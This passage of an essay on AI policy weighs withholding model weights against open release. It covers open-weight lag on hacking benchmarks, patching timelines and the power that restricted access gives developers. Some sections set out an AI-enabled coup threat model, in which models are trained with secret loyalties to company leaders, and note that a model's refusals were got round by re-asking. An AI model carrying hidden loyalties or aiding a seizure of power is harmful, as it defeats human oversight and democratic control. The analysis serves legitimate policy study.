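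Theft of the weights would end the delay immediately for the thief. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) notes that as more groups build large models, propagandists become more likely to get hold of one, "legitimately or via theft". Weights can also leak, as Stable Diffusion's did before their planned release. The American accusations of 2026 concern copied answers, not stolen weights, but this is only weak evidence that nobody has stolen any. A foreign intelligence service that took a model for its own use would have strong reason to keep the theft secret, and the developer might never find out. Withholding could then fail completely against that government while still working against criminals.

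### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers can measure how soon open-weight models catch up without knowing which of these routes mattered most. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single score for each model. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

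The word "significantly" makes a large difference. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch required it to have the higher score outright, the lag rose to six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. With a difference that small, Kimi K2.6 could still count as having caught up under the 5% rule, which is generous to open-weight models.

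AISI measured hacking ability separately, testing GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). In the first test, each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged in difficulty from suitable for a technically minded beginner to suitable for an expert with over ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier.

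The second test used The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company network. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking even when new. AISI's headline range of four to seven months therefore understates V4-Pro's lag on long attacks. AISI considers this test weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer networks to test on.

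In 2025 AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months, so the gap seemed to be closing. But in October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on hacking. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that a separate Lyptus Research study of 291 tasks estimated a lag of 5.7 months. These figures come from different tests and models, so they don't establish whether the lag is shrinking, but all of them are several months rather than several years.

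An unusually large advance may take longer to copy. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* places Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability. If open-weight models stayed six months behind that trend, they would reach Mythos Preview's level in about 13 months. This projection is rough because the trend may have become steeper. AISI warns that its figures do not predict how soon open-weight models will repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

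### Why a lag on tests can differ from a lag in use

A model can be less useful than its scores on public tests suggest, particularly if its developer targeted those tests in training. Epoch acknowledges that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, which developers can't prepare for. *How far behind are open models*, a forum post, estimates that public tests make the gap between open and closed models look almost half its real size. It adds that outside companies sometimes run open-weight models badly, which could make the gap on private tests look too large.

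Experience with DeepSeek's R1 also suggests that open models become useful some time after they score well on benchmarks. R1 caused a sensation in January 2025, but hardly anyone used it for economically valuable work, according to Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*. They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are the first open models that can do many of the programming tasks people pay Anthropic for. Criminals who need a model to work reliably for hours may also have to wait for later models.

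Epoch's comparison also omits models that developers never release, so the best closed model in existence may be further ahead than the best one in the index.

However, an attacker only needs a model that is good enough for their target, and a hospital with two IT technicians is an easier target than a bank. A cheaper model also allows more attempts. AISI estimated that one attempt on its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could try about 70 times with V4-Pro for the price of one Opus attempt. The extra attempts would help if V4-Pro's failures were partly due to chance, but not if it always failed at the same step.

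Because of its safeguards, the older closed model refuses or filters many hacking requests from the public. V4-Pro also occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but AISI got round this by asking again. An open-weight model that only equals last winter's closed model may therefore still be the most capable hacking tool criminals have had access to.

### How much defenders can repair

A delay is most useful when defenders can fix the weakness that the model would exploit. Suppose a software company fixes half of the remaining flaws in its program every 60 days. The share left after t days is 0.5^(t/60), so a quarter remain after 120 days and about 9% after 210 days. These periods are close to AISI's estimates of four and seven months.

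The company's customers also have to install the repairs. Suppose our hospital is much slower and removes half of the remaining flaws from its computers every 240 days.

| Length of delay | Flaws removed by the fast company | Flaws removed by the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 15% | 4% |
| 60 days | 50% | 16% |
| 120 days | 75% | 29% |
| 210 days | 91% | 45% |

Each extra month of delay helps the fast company less than the one before, because it has already repaired most of the flaws it is going to find. The hospital's gains shrink more slowly, and it would still remove more than half as many flaws in the seventh month as in the first.

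Removing 91% of the flaws doesn't prevent 91% of attacks. If the program began with 1,000 flaws, 88 would remain, and an attacker might need only one. The remaining flaws might be much harder to find, though, if defenders had searched with a better model than the attacker's. The example also assumes programmers don't add new flaws while repairing old ones.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, offers some evidence of fast repair. It fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after getting access to Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Mozilla credits both more capable models and better methods of directing them. It claims in its announcement *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders "finally have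 a chance to win, decisively". That may be true for Firefox, but nobody knows how many flaws remain, and few software makers have Mozilla's security staff or had such early access.

Repairs can also help attackers. Firefox's code is public, so anyone can find a bug by comparing the versions before and after its repair. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months because some users are slow to update. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published repairs into working attacks before users had received the update. It did this for six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each, and the attacks needed only one click from the victim. Keeping the bug report private is much less useful if a cheap model can reconstruct the bug from the repair. Defenders therefore need time to deliver repairs as well as to write them.

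### Why biology is harder to repair

Developing, testing and distributing a vaccine or drug takes much longer than fixing a software flaw, and defenders may not know which pathogen to prepare for. A model that helped someone make a dangerous virus could therefore still be nearly as dangerous after a seven-month delay. If better defences reduced the danger by 5% a year, that delay would reduce it by only about 3%.

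Some defenses can be strengthened sooner. After Microsoft's researchers found that redesigned toxins could get past the screening of DNA orders, companies widely adopted better screening within ten months. This made one route harder to use but left the human body as vulnerable as before. The fix also took longer than the measured lag in hacking, although AISI cautions against applying its figures to other abilities, and a biological model might take more or less time to copy.

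Delay can still be worthwhile in biology because each month of it avoids a month of the danger the model adds. But where the danger barely declines over time, the developer has to keep withholding the model to keep the benefit, and this becomes harder as others catch up. Filtering the training data, controlling new data on dangerous viruses and screening DNA orders are more promising because they do not depend on one company staying ahead.

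### When a bigger lead leaks faster

A developer's own pace may also affect the lag. Bostrom considers a country with far better weapons than its enemies. It could invest heavily to extend its lead, but he suggests that information may leak faster as the gap grows, so perhaps the country can't stay more than about one generation of weapons ahead. If so, inventing new generations sooner would not extend the lead, and would only bring both sides more quickly to weapons that make war more destructive.

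His suggestion implies that defenders get less time to prepare when AI development speeds up. If a developer produces a new generation of models every 12 months and its rivals are always one generation behind, defenders have 12 months to prepare for each new ability before an unrestricted version appears. If the developer and its rivals both speed up to a generation every six months, the lead is still one generation, but defenders have only six months.

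Something like this is plausible in AI because a much better model gives rivals better answers to train on, shows that a larger improvement is possible, and is more worth stealing. AISI found that the lag in hacking had narrowed even though the best closed models had advanced rapidly up to February 2026. This fits Bostrom's suggestion, but it also fits the simpler explanation that Chinese developers improved their own methods.

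Bostrom recommends that a leader with great superiority advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead. No AI developer is in that position. OpenAI matched Mythos Preview on AISI's network within weeks, so if Anthropic had slowed down alone, it might have lost its lead without giving defenders much more time. The advice makes more sense for several leading developers acting together. A developer that withholds its weights while hurrying to build the next model may be shortening the delay it is trying to create.

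### One short delay or many

A sceptic could reasonably say that a four-month delay is hardly worth the trouble. Many hospitals would not have finished installing their updates by then, and once an open-weight model catches up, anyone can use it indefinitely. The limited preview of GPT-5.6 lasted 13 days, in which even the fast company in the example above would have repaired only about 14% of its flaws.

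This argument covers only one delay, but developers release new models several times a year, and each can give defenders another head start. Suppose software companies always get the best model four months before attackers get an equally capable one without safeguards. Each time attackers gain a new ability, the fast company will have repaired 75% of the flaws they can find with it. The company's lead never grows beyond four months, but it lasts as long as the pattern continues. Our hospital would have repaired only 29% of the flaws each time.

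Some people who are alarmed by open-weight models still think the head start has helped. The blog post *a year to fix security* argues that GLM-5.3 Flash makes automated attacks available to almost anyone, but also that programmes such as Project Glasswing did a lot of good by finding and fixing flaws before that happened.

Open-weight developers can use short delays too. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights only after two weeks of testing with vetted security partners, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. Two weeks might be enough to repair a few critical flaws that the model had already found, but it would not be enough to install the repairs on most hospitals' computers.

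The case for repeated delays depends on defenders having the model during each one. If a developer withholds a model from everyone, software companies gain time but no new way to find flaws, and they may not know what to look for. The small company that makes our hospital's appointment system is in the same position whenever only large organisations get early access. It may not be able to search its code with such a model until an open-weight version comes out, and criminals would get that version on the same day.

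## The power that restricted access gives to developers

Anthropic chose which partners could use Mythos Preview, starting with large firms and organisations that maintain important software. It may have chosen well, but the company that makes our hospital's appointment system went without access, and neither the company nor the hospital had a say. Some critics of restricted access object to this power more than to any particular decision a developer makes with it. Their objection bears on the fifth premise, that the drawbacks of withholding weights are smaller than the harm it avoids, because the developer's power is one of those drawbacks.

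### Holding a model and renting one

In 2019 Jeremy Howard did not know whether OpenAI should release GPT-2. Four years later he was much surer of his position. A group of researchers, many of them connected to OpenAI and Google, had proposed that governments set safety standards for frontier models and perhaps license their developers. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, replied that such rules could create a dangerous imbalance of power. His argument runs roughly as follows:

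1. A frontier model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, so nobody can guarantee that its users will do no harm with it.
2. A rule that demands such a guarantee therefore forces developers to keep the model and offer the public only a narrow service based on it.
3. People who hold the full model can do far more than people who use the service. They can fine-tune it freely, study and change its weights, and use it to build the next model faster.
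4. If AI becomes extremely powerful, the few companies with full models gain an advantage over everyone else, including the governments that regulate them.
5. Anyone who wants power then needs a full model, and can train one, steal one, or rise to the top of an organisation that has one. Howard expects this to end badly, because large differences in power have often led to violence.

Anthropic's paired models only partly support the third step. Fable 5 was effectively as good as Mythos 5 for writing reports, but the difference was large for finding software flaws. Anthropic's staff could also alter the weights, which no customer could do.

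Howard also argues that control would fail, since weights are easy to copy and people could train models together on the processors in their gaming computers. This is in tension with his fear of a monopoly, because no company could stay ahead for long if copies spread easily. He answers that the copies would reach governments, criminals and people with the right friends, while everyone else kept using the limited service. He therefore predicts a society of "haves" and "have-nots" even if companies guard their weights badly.

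His argument is about AI that becomes the most powerful technology in history. If progress stalls, he thinks the proposed rules would be a shame, but society could live with them. But a very powerful model would also be the most dangerous kind to publish. A developer can't settle whether it should keep the weights private by showing how powerful its model is, because that strengthens both the case for withholding them and the case against letting one company control them.

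Brooks is more concerned about economic dependence. Businesses already rely on search engines, cloud computing and social media that they can't inspect or adapt, and his "digital feudalism" extends this situation. If our hospital held a model's weights, it could test the model for hidden faults, train it on local medical practice, and keep patients' records on its own machines. Without the weights, it has to trust the provider's promise to keep those records confidential. By August 2025, developers with access to weights had shared over 160,000 altered versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama.

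Brooks noticed that OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss two days before it launched the more capable GPT-5, whose weights it did not release. Meta, once the best-known advocate of open models, was delaying its largest one. He concluded that companies were settling on releasing models behind the frontier openly and keeping their best ones behind paywalls. Under that pattern, a business can run an older model itself but has to pay the developer for access to the newest.

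In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, written in mid-2026, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, accepts that advanced AI could help people make biological weapons and attack computers. But he objects that a handful of private companies now decide who may work at the frontier, which lines of research they may follow, and how much everyone else can see. Universities produced many of the ideas behind modern AI, yet he says they are essentially unable to use the most advanced systems. He writes that "good intentions are not a governance system", though he thinks many of the people who run the leading companies are thoughtful.

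Konwinski compares AI to the early internet, which telecommunications and computing companies had strong reasons to close. It stayed open because people such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee designed it so that anyone could build on it without permission. The comparison shows that openness can depend on a few early decisions, but it is a weaker guide to what openness would achieve in AI. A student could put up a website for almost nothing once the web's rules were public, but by Konwinski's own account a new frontier model costs billions of dollars to train.

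### Kantrowitz on people who keep secrets

Bostrom anticipated part of this objection in the paper that defined information hazards. He warns that restrictions on information have often served special interests, and quotes Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist who wrote about official secrecy at the end of the Cold War. Kantrowitz described "secrecy insiders", who work in organisations where knowing deeper secrets brings higher status. He wrote that for many of them "access to classified information is the chief source of their power", so he was not surprised that they saw publication as a danger to the nation.

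A person whose career depends on secrets may sincerely overestimate how many secrets their country needs. Bostrom concludes that outsiders often have reason to be sceptical when insiders say that nobody else should examine what they do.

Unlike Kantrowitz's officials, who lose nothing by never releasing a document, AI companies earn money by letting people use their models. Commercial bias should therefore push them towards selling controlled access, and away from both publishing the weights and locking the model up. The argument for withholding weights supports the same policy, which is a good reason to check that argument carefully.

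Kantrowitz (1989), in *The Weapon of Openness*, defined openness as public access to the information people need for making public decisions. He admitted that openness also strengthens adversaries, and asked whether a society gains more from it than it loses. The forum post *thoughts on the weapon of openness* summarises his answer as being that secrecy does more harm than good in the long term, even where it is tempting in the short term. According to Bostrom, Kantrowitz thought this was true even of military strength, at least in peacetime.

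Given his definition, Kantrowitz's argument is much stronger against secrecy about a model's abilities than against withholding the model. Citizens deciding whether to regulate models like Mythos Preview need to know what such models can do to a hospital, but they don't need a copy of the weights.

Restricting access to a model can give its developer several powers, and it can have one without the others. Some of these powers are informational. The developer may be the only one who can use the model or who knows what the model can do, and it may see what users ask. It can also choose who benefits from the model.

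### Exclusive use: mathematics from an unreleased model

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that they cover 372 groups of results, including solutions to hundreds of open questions. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and nearly all the results came from one AI agent answering one prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which OpenAI sells to the public.

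In this case, OpenAI's advantage came from exclusive use of the model. Many mathematicians could have afforded three hours of computing, but without the model they could not have produced these results in the same way.

OpenAI could have kept the weights without keeping this advantage. If it had offered the model through an API, mathematicians could have posed the same problems themselves. The reasons for withholding weights are reasons to offer an API instead, so they justify keeping a model entirely private only if the safeguards are too weak for any public service. OpenAI said it was working to release the model responsibly but gave no date, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

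An earlier result shows a different source of power. On 8 September OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations for fluid motion can break down, with some part of the fluid reaching infinite speed. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution. The proof by OpenAI's system, if correct, shows that a breakdown can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Independent mathematicians had not finished reviewing the proof when OpenAI announced it.

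Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 agents for about 88 hours, which would take a single agent about a century. OpenAI said that a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million. Very few mathematicians could have paid that much, even if the model had been on public sale. OpenAI could do it because it had enormous numbers of processors available.

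A company that proves theorems and gives them away can still disadvantage other people, because it gets the first chance to use each new model on problems they may have worked on for years. OpenAI published the manuscripts under an open licence and said it would not claim the $1 million. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that the company had also offered 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free use of its best ChatGPT models. But that offer could not include a model OpenAI had not released. The company regularly tests unreleased models on open problems. One had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős in May, and OpenAI published ten more results in August.

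In mathematics, the harm is mostly to careers and to how the profession works. Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration that competition among AI companies could damage their subject. Exclusive access could matter more in fields where a company has no reason to publish its results. A company with three months' exclusive use of a model that was excellent at trading shares or designing processors could keep both the results and the profits.

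People who only rent models can still do advanced research. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had collaborated privately on related problems for about a year. They used several companies' models, and Buckmaster paid for the computing himself, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's breakthrough solution for the elusive Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy*. By August they had obtained similar breakdown results for two simpler sets of equations. So customers with ordinary access got quite close to the frontier of a very hard subject, though OpenAI then went further in under four days.

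### Exclusive knowledge: claims that outsiders can't check

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, banks and other companies hurried to work out how much danger they were in. Waters reported in *Anthropic's Mythos cyber scare signals the economics of AI scarcity* that Anthropic had not fully disclosed its test results, which made them hard for researchers to validate. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, thought the same warning could just as well have come six months earlier or later. Anthropic had already claimed that Claude Opus 4.6, a model anyone could use, had found 500 serious flaws.

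Better evidence came the same month, when AISI tested Mythos Preview and found it clearly ahead of earlier models. Mozilla also fixed hundreds of bugs with its help. Both results supported Anthropic's main claim that the model was unusually good at hacking. But AISI and Mozilla could check this claim only because Anthropic gave them access. A developer with exclusive knowledge of a model also influences who gets to test it.

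OpenAI's work in mathematics shows how disclosure can reduce the problem without removing it. In September the company said its internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems, but did not say which. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that mathematicians complained about the lack of detail. Until OpenAI released the papers in October, someone working on one of those problems could not have known that the company already had a solution.

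Once OpenAI published the manuscripts, outsiders could check the proofs without the model. OpenAI had written many of the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. But outsiders could not check how the model had found them. An advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study had recommended that AI companies disclose the model, the prompts and the computing power behind such results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI left out the prompts and the computing time for each problem. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said people should treat claims about solving problems in one attempt as unverified until others could use the model to reproduce the results.

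A proof is unusually easy to check because it contains its own evidence. The best evidence that a model can break into hospitals would be a working attack on a hospital, and publishing that would cause the harm the developer wants to prevent. A developer with a good reason to withhold a model therefore often has a good reason to withhold the evidence of its danger too. Anthropic's cryptographic hashes for unrepaired flaws only partly solved this problem, because nobody could use them to judge the danger at the time.

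Governments have the same difficulty with military secrets. *Security Classification of Information*, a study of official secrecy in the United States, describes officials who claim inside knowledge, decline to share it even with most members of Congress, and say that others would agree with them if they knew the facts. Citizens then have to accept the decision without seeing the reasons. The study cites secrecy about radioactive fallout from nuclear tests in the 1950s and 1960s as an example of unnecessary secrecy. Anthropic was in the same position as these citizens when the US issued its order against Fable 5, because the company said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

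### When a warning is also good for business

People who could not check Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview looked at the company's motives. Schneier said Anthropic was already struggling to meet demand for its programming agent and could not have supplied Mythos to everyone. Waters added that mystery helped Anthropic and OpenAI, which were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors worried that AI models were becoming interchangeable, and a model too dangerous to sell would seem different from its competitors. He concluded that outsiders could not tell how much of the restriction was caution and how much was self-interest.

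A developer's self-interest affects how much an outsider should learn from its warning alone, but it does not make the warning false. Anthropic could have lacked the computers to serve the public, enjoyed the publicity, and still been right about the danger.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one new model in five is too dangerous to publish, and that a developer with such a model warns the public 90% of the time. If the developer gains nothing from a false alarm, it might raise one for only 5% of safe models. Its warning would then raise the probability of danger from 20% to 82%. If alarms also attract customers, and the developer raises them for 30% of safe models, the same warning raises the probability to only 43%. The warning is still evidence of danger, but it leaves much more for independent testers to settle.

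A warning is more convincing when the developer loses money by acting on it. OpenAI lost time against competitors when it paused some of its training for two weeks. Anthropic's $100 million in credits for Mythos partners makes simple profiteering less likely, as Waters accepts, although free credits can also win long-term customers. The critics have interests too, so their arguments deserve the same scrutiny as the developers' warnings. Brooks used to work for a company that built its business around open models, and Konwinski is helping to organise the open research effort he recommends.

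### Sight of users: what the logs contain

Buckmaster and Alpöge put all the drafts for their project into sessions with Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. When Buckmaster learned that OpenAI had obtained a related result, he asked whether its model had trained on those sessions or could access them. In Engadget's *What's going on with OpenAI and the Navier-Stokes controversy?*, he says OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but did not answer when he asked again about training. Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* that the company denies any ties to other research.

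The dates do not settle the question. The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) reports OpenAI's account that its agents started on 1 September, after the company heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Clay Institute's problems, and finished on 5 September. Buckmaster first wrote to OpenAI on 3 September and spoke to its researchers on 6 September. If those dates are right, OpenAI did not get the idea for the project from talking to him. But he and Alpöge had finished their main results by 15 August, so some of their drafts were probably on OpenAI's computers before its agents started.

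Buckmaster was also suspicious because OpenAI had studied fluids under an outside force, the version of the problem that his team had quietly chosen. The overlap could be innocent, since he and Alpöge had built on earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and OpenAI may have drawn on the same work. A rumour that somebody had succeeded would also have made the problem look worth the computing time.

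No public evidence shows that OpenAI used the drafts, but Buckmaster could not find out whether it had. He had to rely on the word of a company that was both his supplier and his competitor, and OpenAI could not easily have proved its innocence without letting outsiders inspect its systems. A biotechnology firm that discusses a new drug with a model is in a similar position if the model's developer also does drug research.

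The logs an API provider keeps are an example of Bostrom's information infrastructure misuse hazard. He worried about who might inherit a system that collects emails and search queries, and feared that a worse government elsewhere might copy it or cite it as a justification. Requests to AI models could be more revealing, because people give models unfinished research, legal problems and medical histories, and often explain what they intend to do next.

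Anthropic's promise to delete most of its new safety logs after 30 days limits what a future owner or government could find. It doesn't prevent misuse within the 30 days, and customers can't check that the logs are deleted. Bostrom mentions a hope that technology will eventually expose everyone to scrutiny, including the people who do the watching. An API usually allows scrutiny in only one direction, since the provider can read the customer's requests while the customer sees almost nothing of the provider.

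However, the same logs could also reveal a criminal planning an attack on the hospital. A provider could collect less data or let fewer employees read the logs, but one that saw nothing would give up much of the protection that justified the API.

### Choosing who benefits

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two equally good appointment systems. One supplier has searched its code with Mythos Preview, and the other could not get access. It would be sensible for the hospital to buy from the first supplier. Even if the second supplier's programmers are just as careful, it loses the sale because of Anthropic's decision about access. Waters expected that, throughout the software industry, firms that could call their products "Mythos-vetted" would gain a large advantage over rivals that could not.

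Anthropic had a defensible reason for starting with software that hundreds of millions of people use. But its partners gain an advantage as a side effect. The safety argument does not require that advantage, which outlasts the restriction if customers have changed suppliers in the meantime.

Developers would have to choose between customers even if none of their models were dangerous. Waters reports that demand for AI far exceeds the available computing power, so companies already favour the services and customers that bring in the most money. If the shortage continues, he expects prices to rise and many less valuable uses to disappear. A free clinic might then lose access to a model because a bank would pay more.

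A provider can also give different customers different answers. In mid-2026 Anthropic had a policy that could silently make some responses worse when a user appeared to be training a competing model. Researchers complained that Anthropic was changing the model's behaviour without telling users, and Konwinski reports that Anthropic reversed the policy. He thought the policy's content mattered less than the fact that Anthropic "assumed the decision was theirs to make".

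The policy had a safety purpose as well as a commercial one, since distillation can spread dangerous abilities. Its serious fault was that users did not know they were receiving worse answers. By contrast, when Fable 5's filters send a question to an older model, Anthropic tells the user, who can complain, rephrase the question or go elsewhere. A researcher who is not told might publish false conclusions about the model, or give up on a good idea because it seemed not to work.

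Anthropic's reversal is some evidence that public criticism restrains developers, at least while customers can switch to other companies. But critics can only object to a silent policy if they discover it. The restraint may also be temporary, since the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend giving altered answers to suspected copiers, which is much the same practice that researchers had criticised.

Governments may also want to choose who gets access. For 13 days, the US government approved OpenAI's customers for GPT-5.6 individually. This limits a company's discretion but gives the same discretion to officials, who may have their own favourites and are harder for a customer to replace than a supplier.

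### Power from weights and power from computers

A developer that published its model's weights would lose some of these powers and keep others. For each power, the table separates the part that depends on withholding the weights from the part that depends on owning, or being able to rent, many processors.

| Power | What withholding the weights adds | What having the computers adds |
|---|---|---|
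| Exclusive use | Nobody else can run the model without the developer's limits, or alter it; without an API, nobody else can use it at all | The owner can run far more copies than anyone else |
| Exclusive knowledge | Outsiders can run only the tests that the developer permits | The owner can afford larger tests, and finds out first what a new model can do |
| Sight of users | All requests go to the developer or to companies it has approved | Whoever hosts a model can log its users' requests, even if its weights are public |
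| Choice of who benefits | The developer can refuse anyone | The owner decides who gets scarce computing time |

Suppose a developer has enough computers to run a million copies of a model at once, and a university has enough to run a thousand. If the developer publishes the weights, the university goes from having no copies to having a thousand. That could transform the university's research, because its scientists can now study the model and use it as they like. But it does very little to balance the developer's power, because the developer can still run a thousand times as many copies.

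The main reply to Brooks and Konwinski is that costs and scarce processors would concentrate power under any release policy, and both concede part of it. Brooks admits that if progress keeps requiring more computing power, only a few well-funded firms will be able to build frontier models, and they may not keep sharing them. Konwinski doubts that even a well-funded public effort could match the largest companies' budgets. In 2023 Howard thought that $100 million would be enough to train a leading model, an amount that thousands of companies and most governments could afford. Far fewer could afford to train one that cost billions.

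But the reply doesn't justify withholding, because if computing power already gives a few companies a large advantage, a policy that adds exclusive use and knowledge makes it larger. The reply is also weaker for tasks that need little computing. Most of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts took a few hours each, and for work like that, access to the model matters far more than owning a million processors.

According to Buckmaster, whose account OpenAI's staff partly dispute, the company also used its computers as a bargaining tool. He says that when he first wrote to OpenAI, a mathematician there offered him computing time and said it would be useful to avoid competing. Such an offer could be generous, but no university department could match it, regardless of which models were public.

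### How a few people could seize political power

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider what a small group could do with models that were better than human experts at military planning, hacking and designing weapons. An unreleased model that can only prove theorems does not threaten democracy.

The argument starts from the fact that past coups needed many people to cooperate. A general who wants to overthrow a government needs soldiers to obey him, and afterwards he needs officials and workers to keep the country running. If enough of them refuse, he fails. AI systems that could fight, administer and plan would let him do without these people, so their refusal would no longer stop him.

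A small group would also have to control such systems. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A head of government could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obeyed him rather than the law. Executives at an AI company could train a secret loyalty into a model that armies and ministries would later use. Or a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable models and use them for strategy, cyberattacks and developing new weapons.

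These routes could combine. Suppose a company automates most of its own AI research and within months is far ahead of its rivals. Its leaders say little about their best model and offer the public a weaker one. They run hundreds of thousands of copies of the best model, which find flaws in military networks and help design the next generation of systems. The armed forces, afraid of falling behind another country, buy those systems before anyone outside the company understands them well. If the systems are secretly loyal to the company's leaders, those leaders could take control of the armed forces without persuading any soldiers to help.

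Nothing that developers have published suggests that a model available in 2026 could do all of this, but some parts are less hypothetical. OpenAI had thousands of agents work together for days on a private project, which the public learned about afterwards. Anthropic and OpenAI have both continued to use hacking abilities that they withheld from the public. These events show that a company can privately direct a large AI workforce, but not that anyone has tried to misuse one for political ends.

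Competition between developers is probably the best protection at present. OpenAI matched Mythos Preview on AISI's simulated network within weeks, so anyone at either company who planned to seize power with its model would soon have faced a rival with a similar one. As long as several companies' models stay close in capability, no company has exclusive access to the most capable AI for long.

That protection has weaknesses. A company that automated its research might pull ahead faster than its rivals could follow. Rivals also have to know what is happening in time to respond, which is harder if each company keeps its best model secret. Competition between American companies also does little to restrain an American president. In June 2026 the government took Anthropic's best models off the market and controlled who could use OpenAI's, so a president who wanted exclusive access might be able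 to get it from several companies at once.

Withholding weights mainly increases the danger of exclusive access. It matters less if a head of government wants obedient AI soldiers, since he could download an open-weight model and train it to obey him. Developers could also put secret loyalties into published models, though outsiders would be more likely to find them. Someone who fears a coup therefore has at least as much reason to worry about a company's secret internal models as about whether it releases its weights.

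Power could also shift without a coup. Howard worries about a company whose secret model stands between people and most of what they read. Such a company could influence what they believe and censor whatever it chose. This would be hard to notice, because each user would see only their own answers.

How much these dangers should count depends partly on whether their effects would be permanent. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom expects greater openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term, but thinks a judgement of its long-term effects may depend on whether one wants to help people alive today or gives equal importance to all future generations. A coup with advanced AI could affect many generations. People have usually removed dictators through mutinies, strikes and revolts, which work only against a ruler who needs their cooperation, and a ruler with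 advanced AI might not need it. Developers say they withhold weights partly because nobody can recall them after a mistake, but letting a few people gain exclusive control of advanced AI could be just as hard to reverse.

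## Remedies for that power and what each does to misuse

The most direct way to end a developer's exclusive use of a model is to publish the weights. The company that makes our hospital's appointment system could then use the model to search its code, but criminals could also use it without safeguards. Other remedies fall between publishing the weights and leaving every decision to the developer, and each weakens only some of the developer's powers.

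### Whether open weights spread power

Shevlane doubts that giving everyone a technology gives everyone power. His first reason draws on a distinction made by Wesley Hohfeld, an early twentieth-century American legal theorist. In Hohfeld's terms, a person has a freedom to do something if they have no duty to refrain from it, and a power if they can change what other people are free or obliged to do. A visitor to a public park may be free to play football there, but only the council has the power to ban football. Opening more parks would give people more freedom to play without giving them more power over the rules.

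A hospital that downloads a model can use it freely, but so can criminals, and the hospital has no say over what they do. The developer loses its power to set rules, and that power doesn't pass to the users. Shevlane therefore separates two meanings of "democratising" AI: letting many people use the technology, and letting people decide together how developers design and offer it. Publishing weights achieves the first but undermines the second, because a community can't enforce a decision about a model that anyone can run in private.

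He is right about the criminals, but the hospital gains more than a freedom. Hohfeld called being beyond someone else's power an "immunity", and a downloaded copy provides something similar. Customers around the world lost Fable 5 within hours of the US order in June 2026, but nobody could have taken a downloaded model from them. A hospital that mainly fears depending on one supplier might value that immunity more than a vote on the supplier's policies.

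Shevlane's second doubt is about who benefits most. If handcuffs become widely available, the power to arrest people doesn't spread evenly, because the law lets police officers use them and mostly forbids everyone else. Likewise, employees can't use their firm's surveillance software on their boss. Many AI tools give more power to people who already have authority, data or money. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, mention an allegation that the Chinese military used Meta's open-weight models although the licence prohibited it. Shevlane points out that a developer with control over access could refuse a government that wanted a model for political repression.

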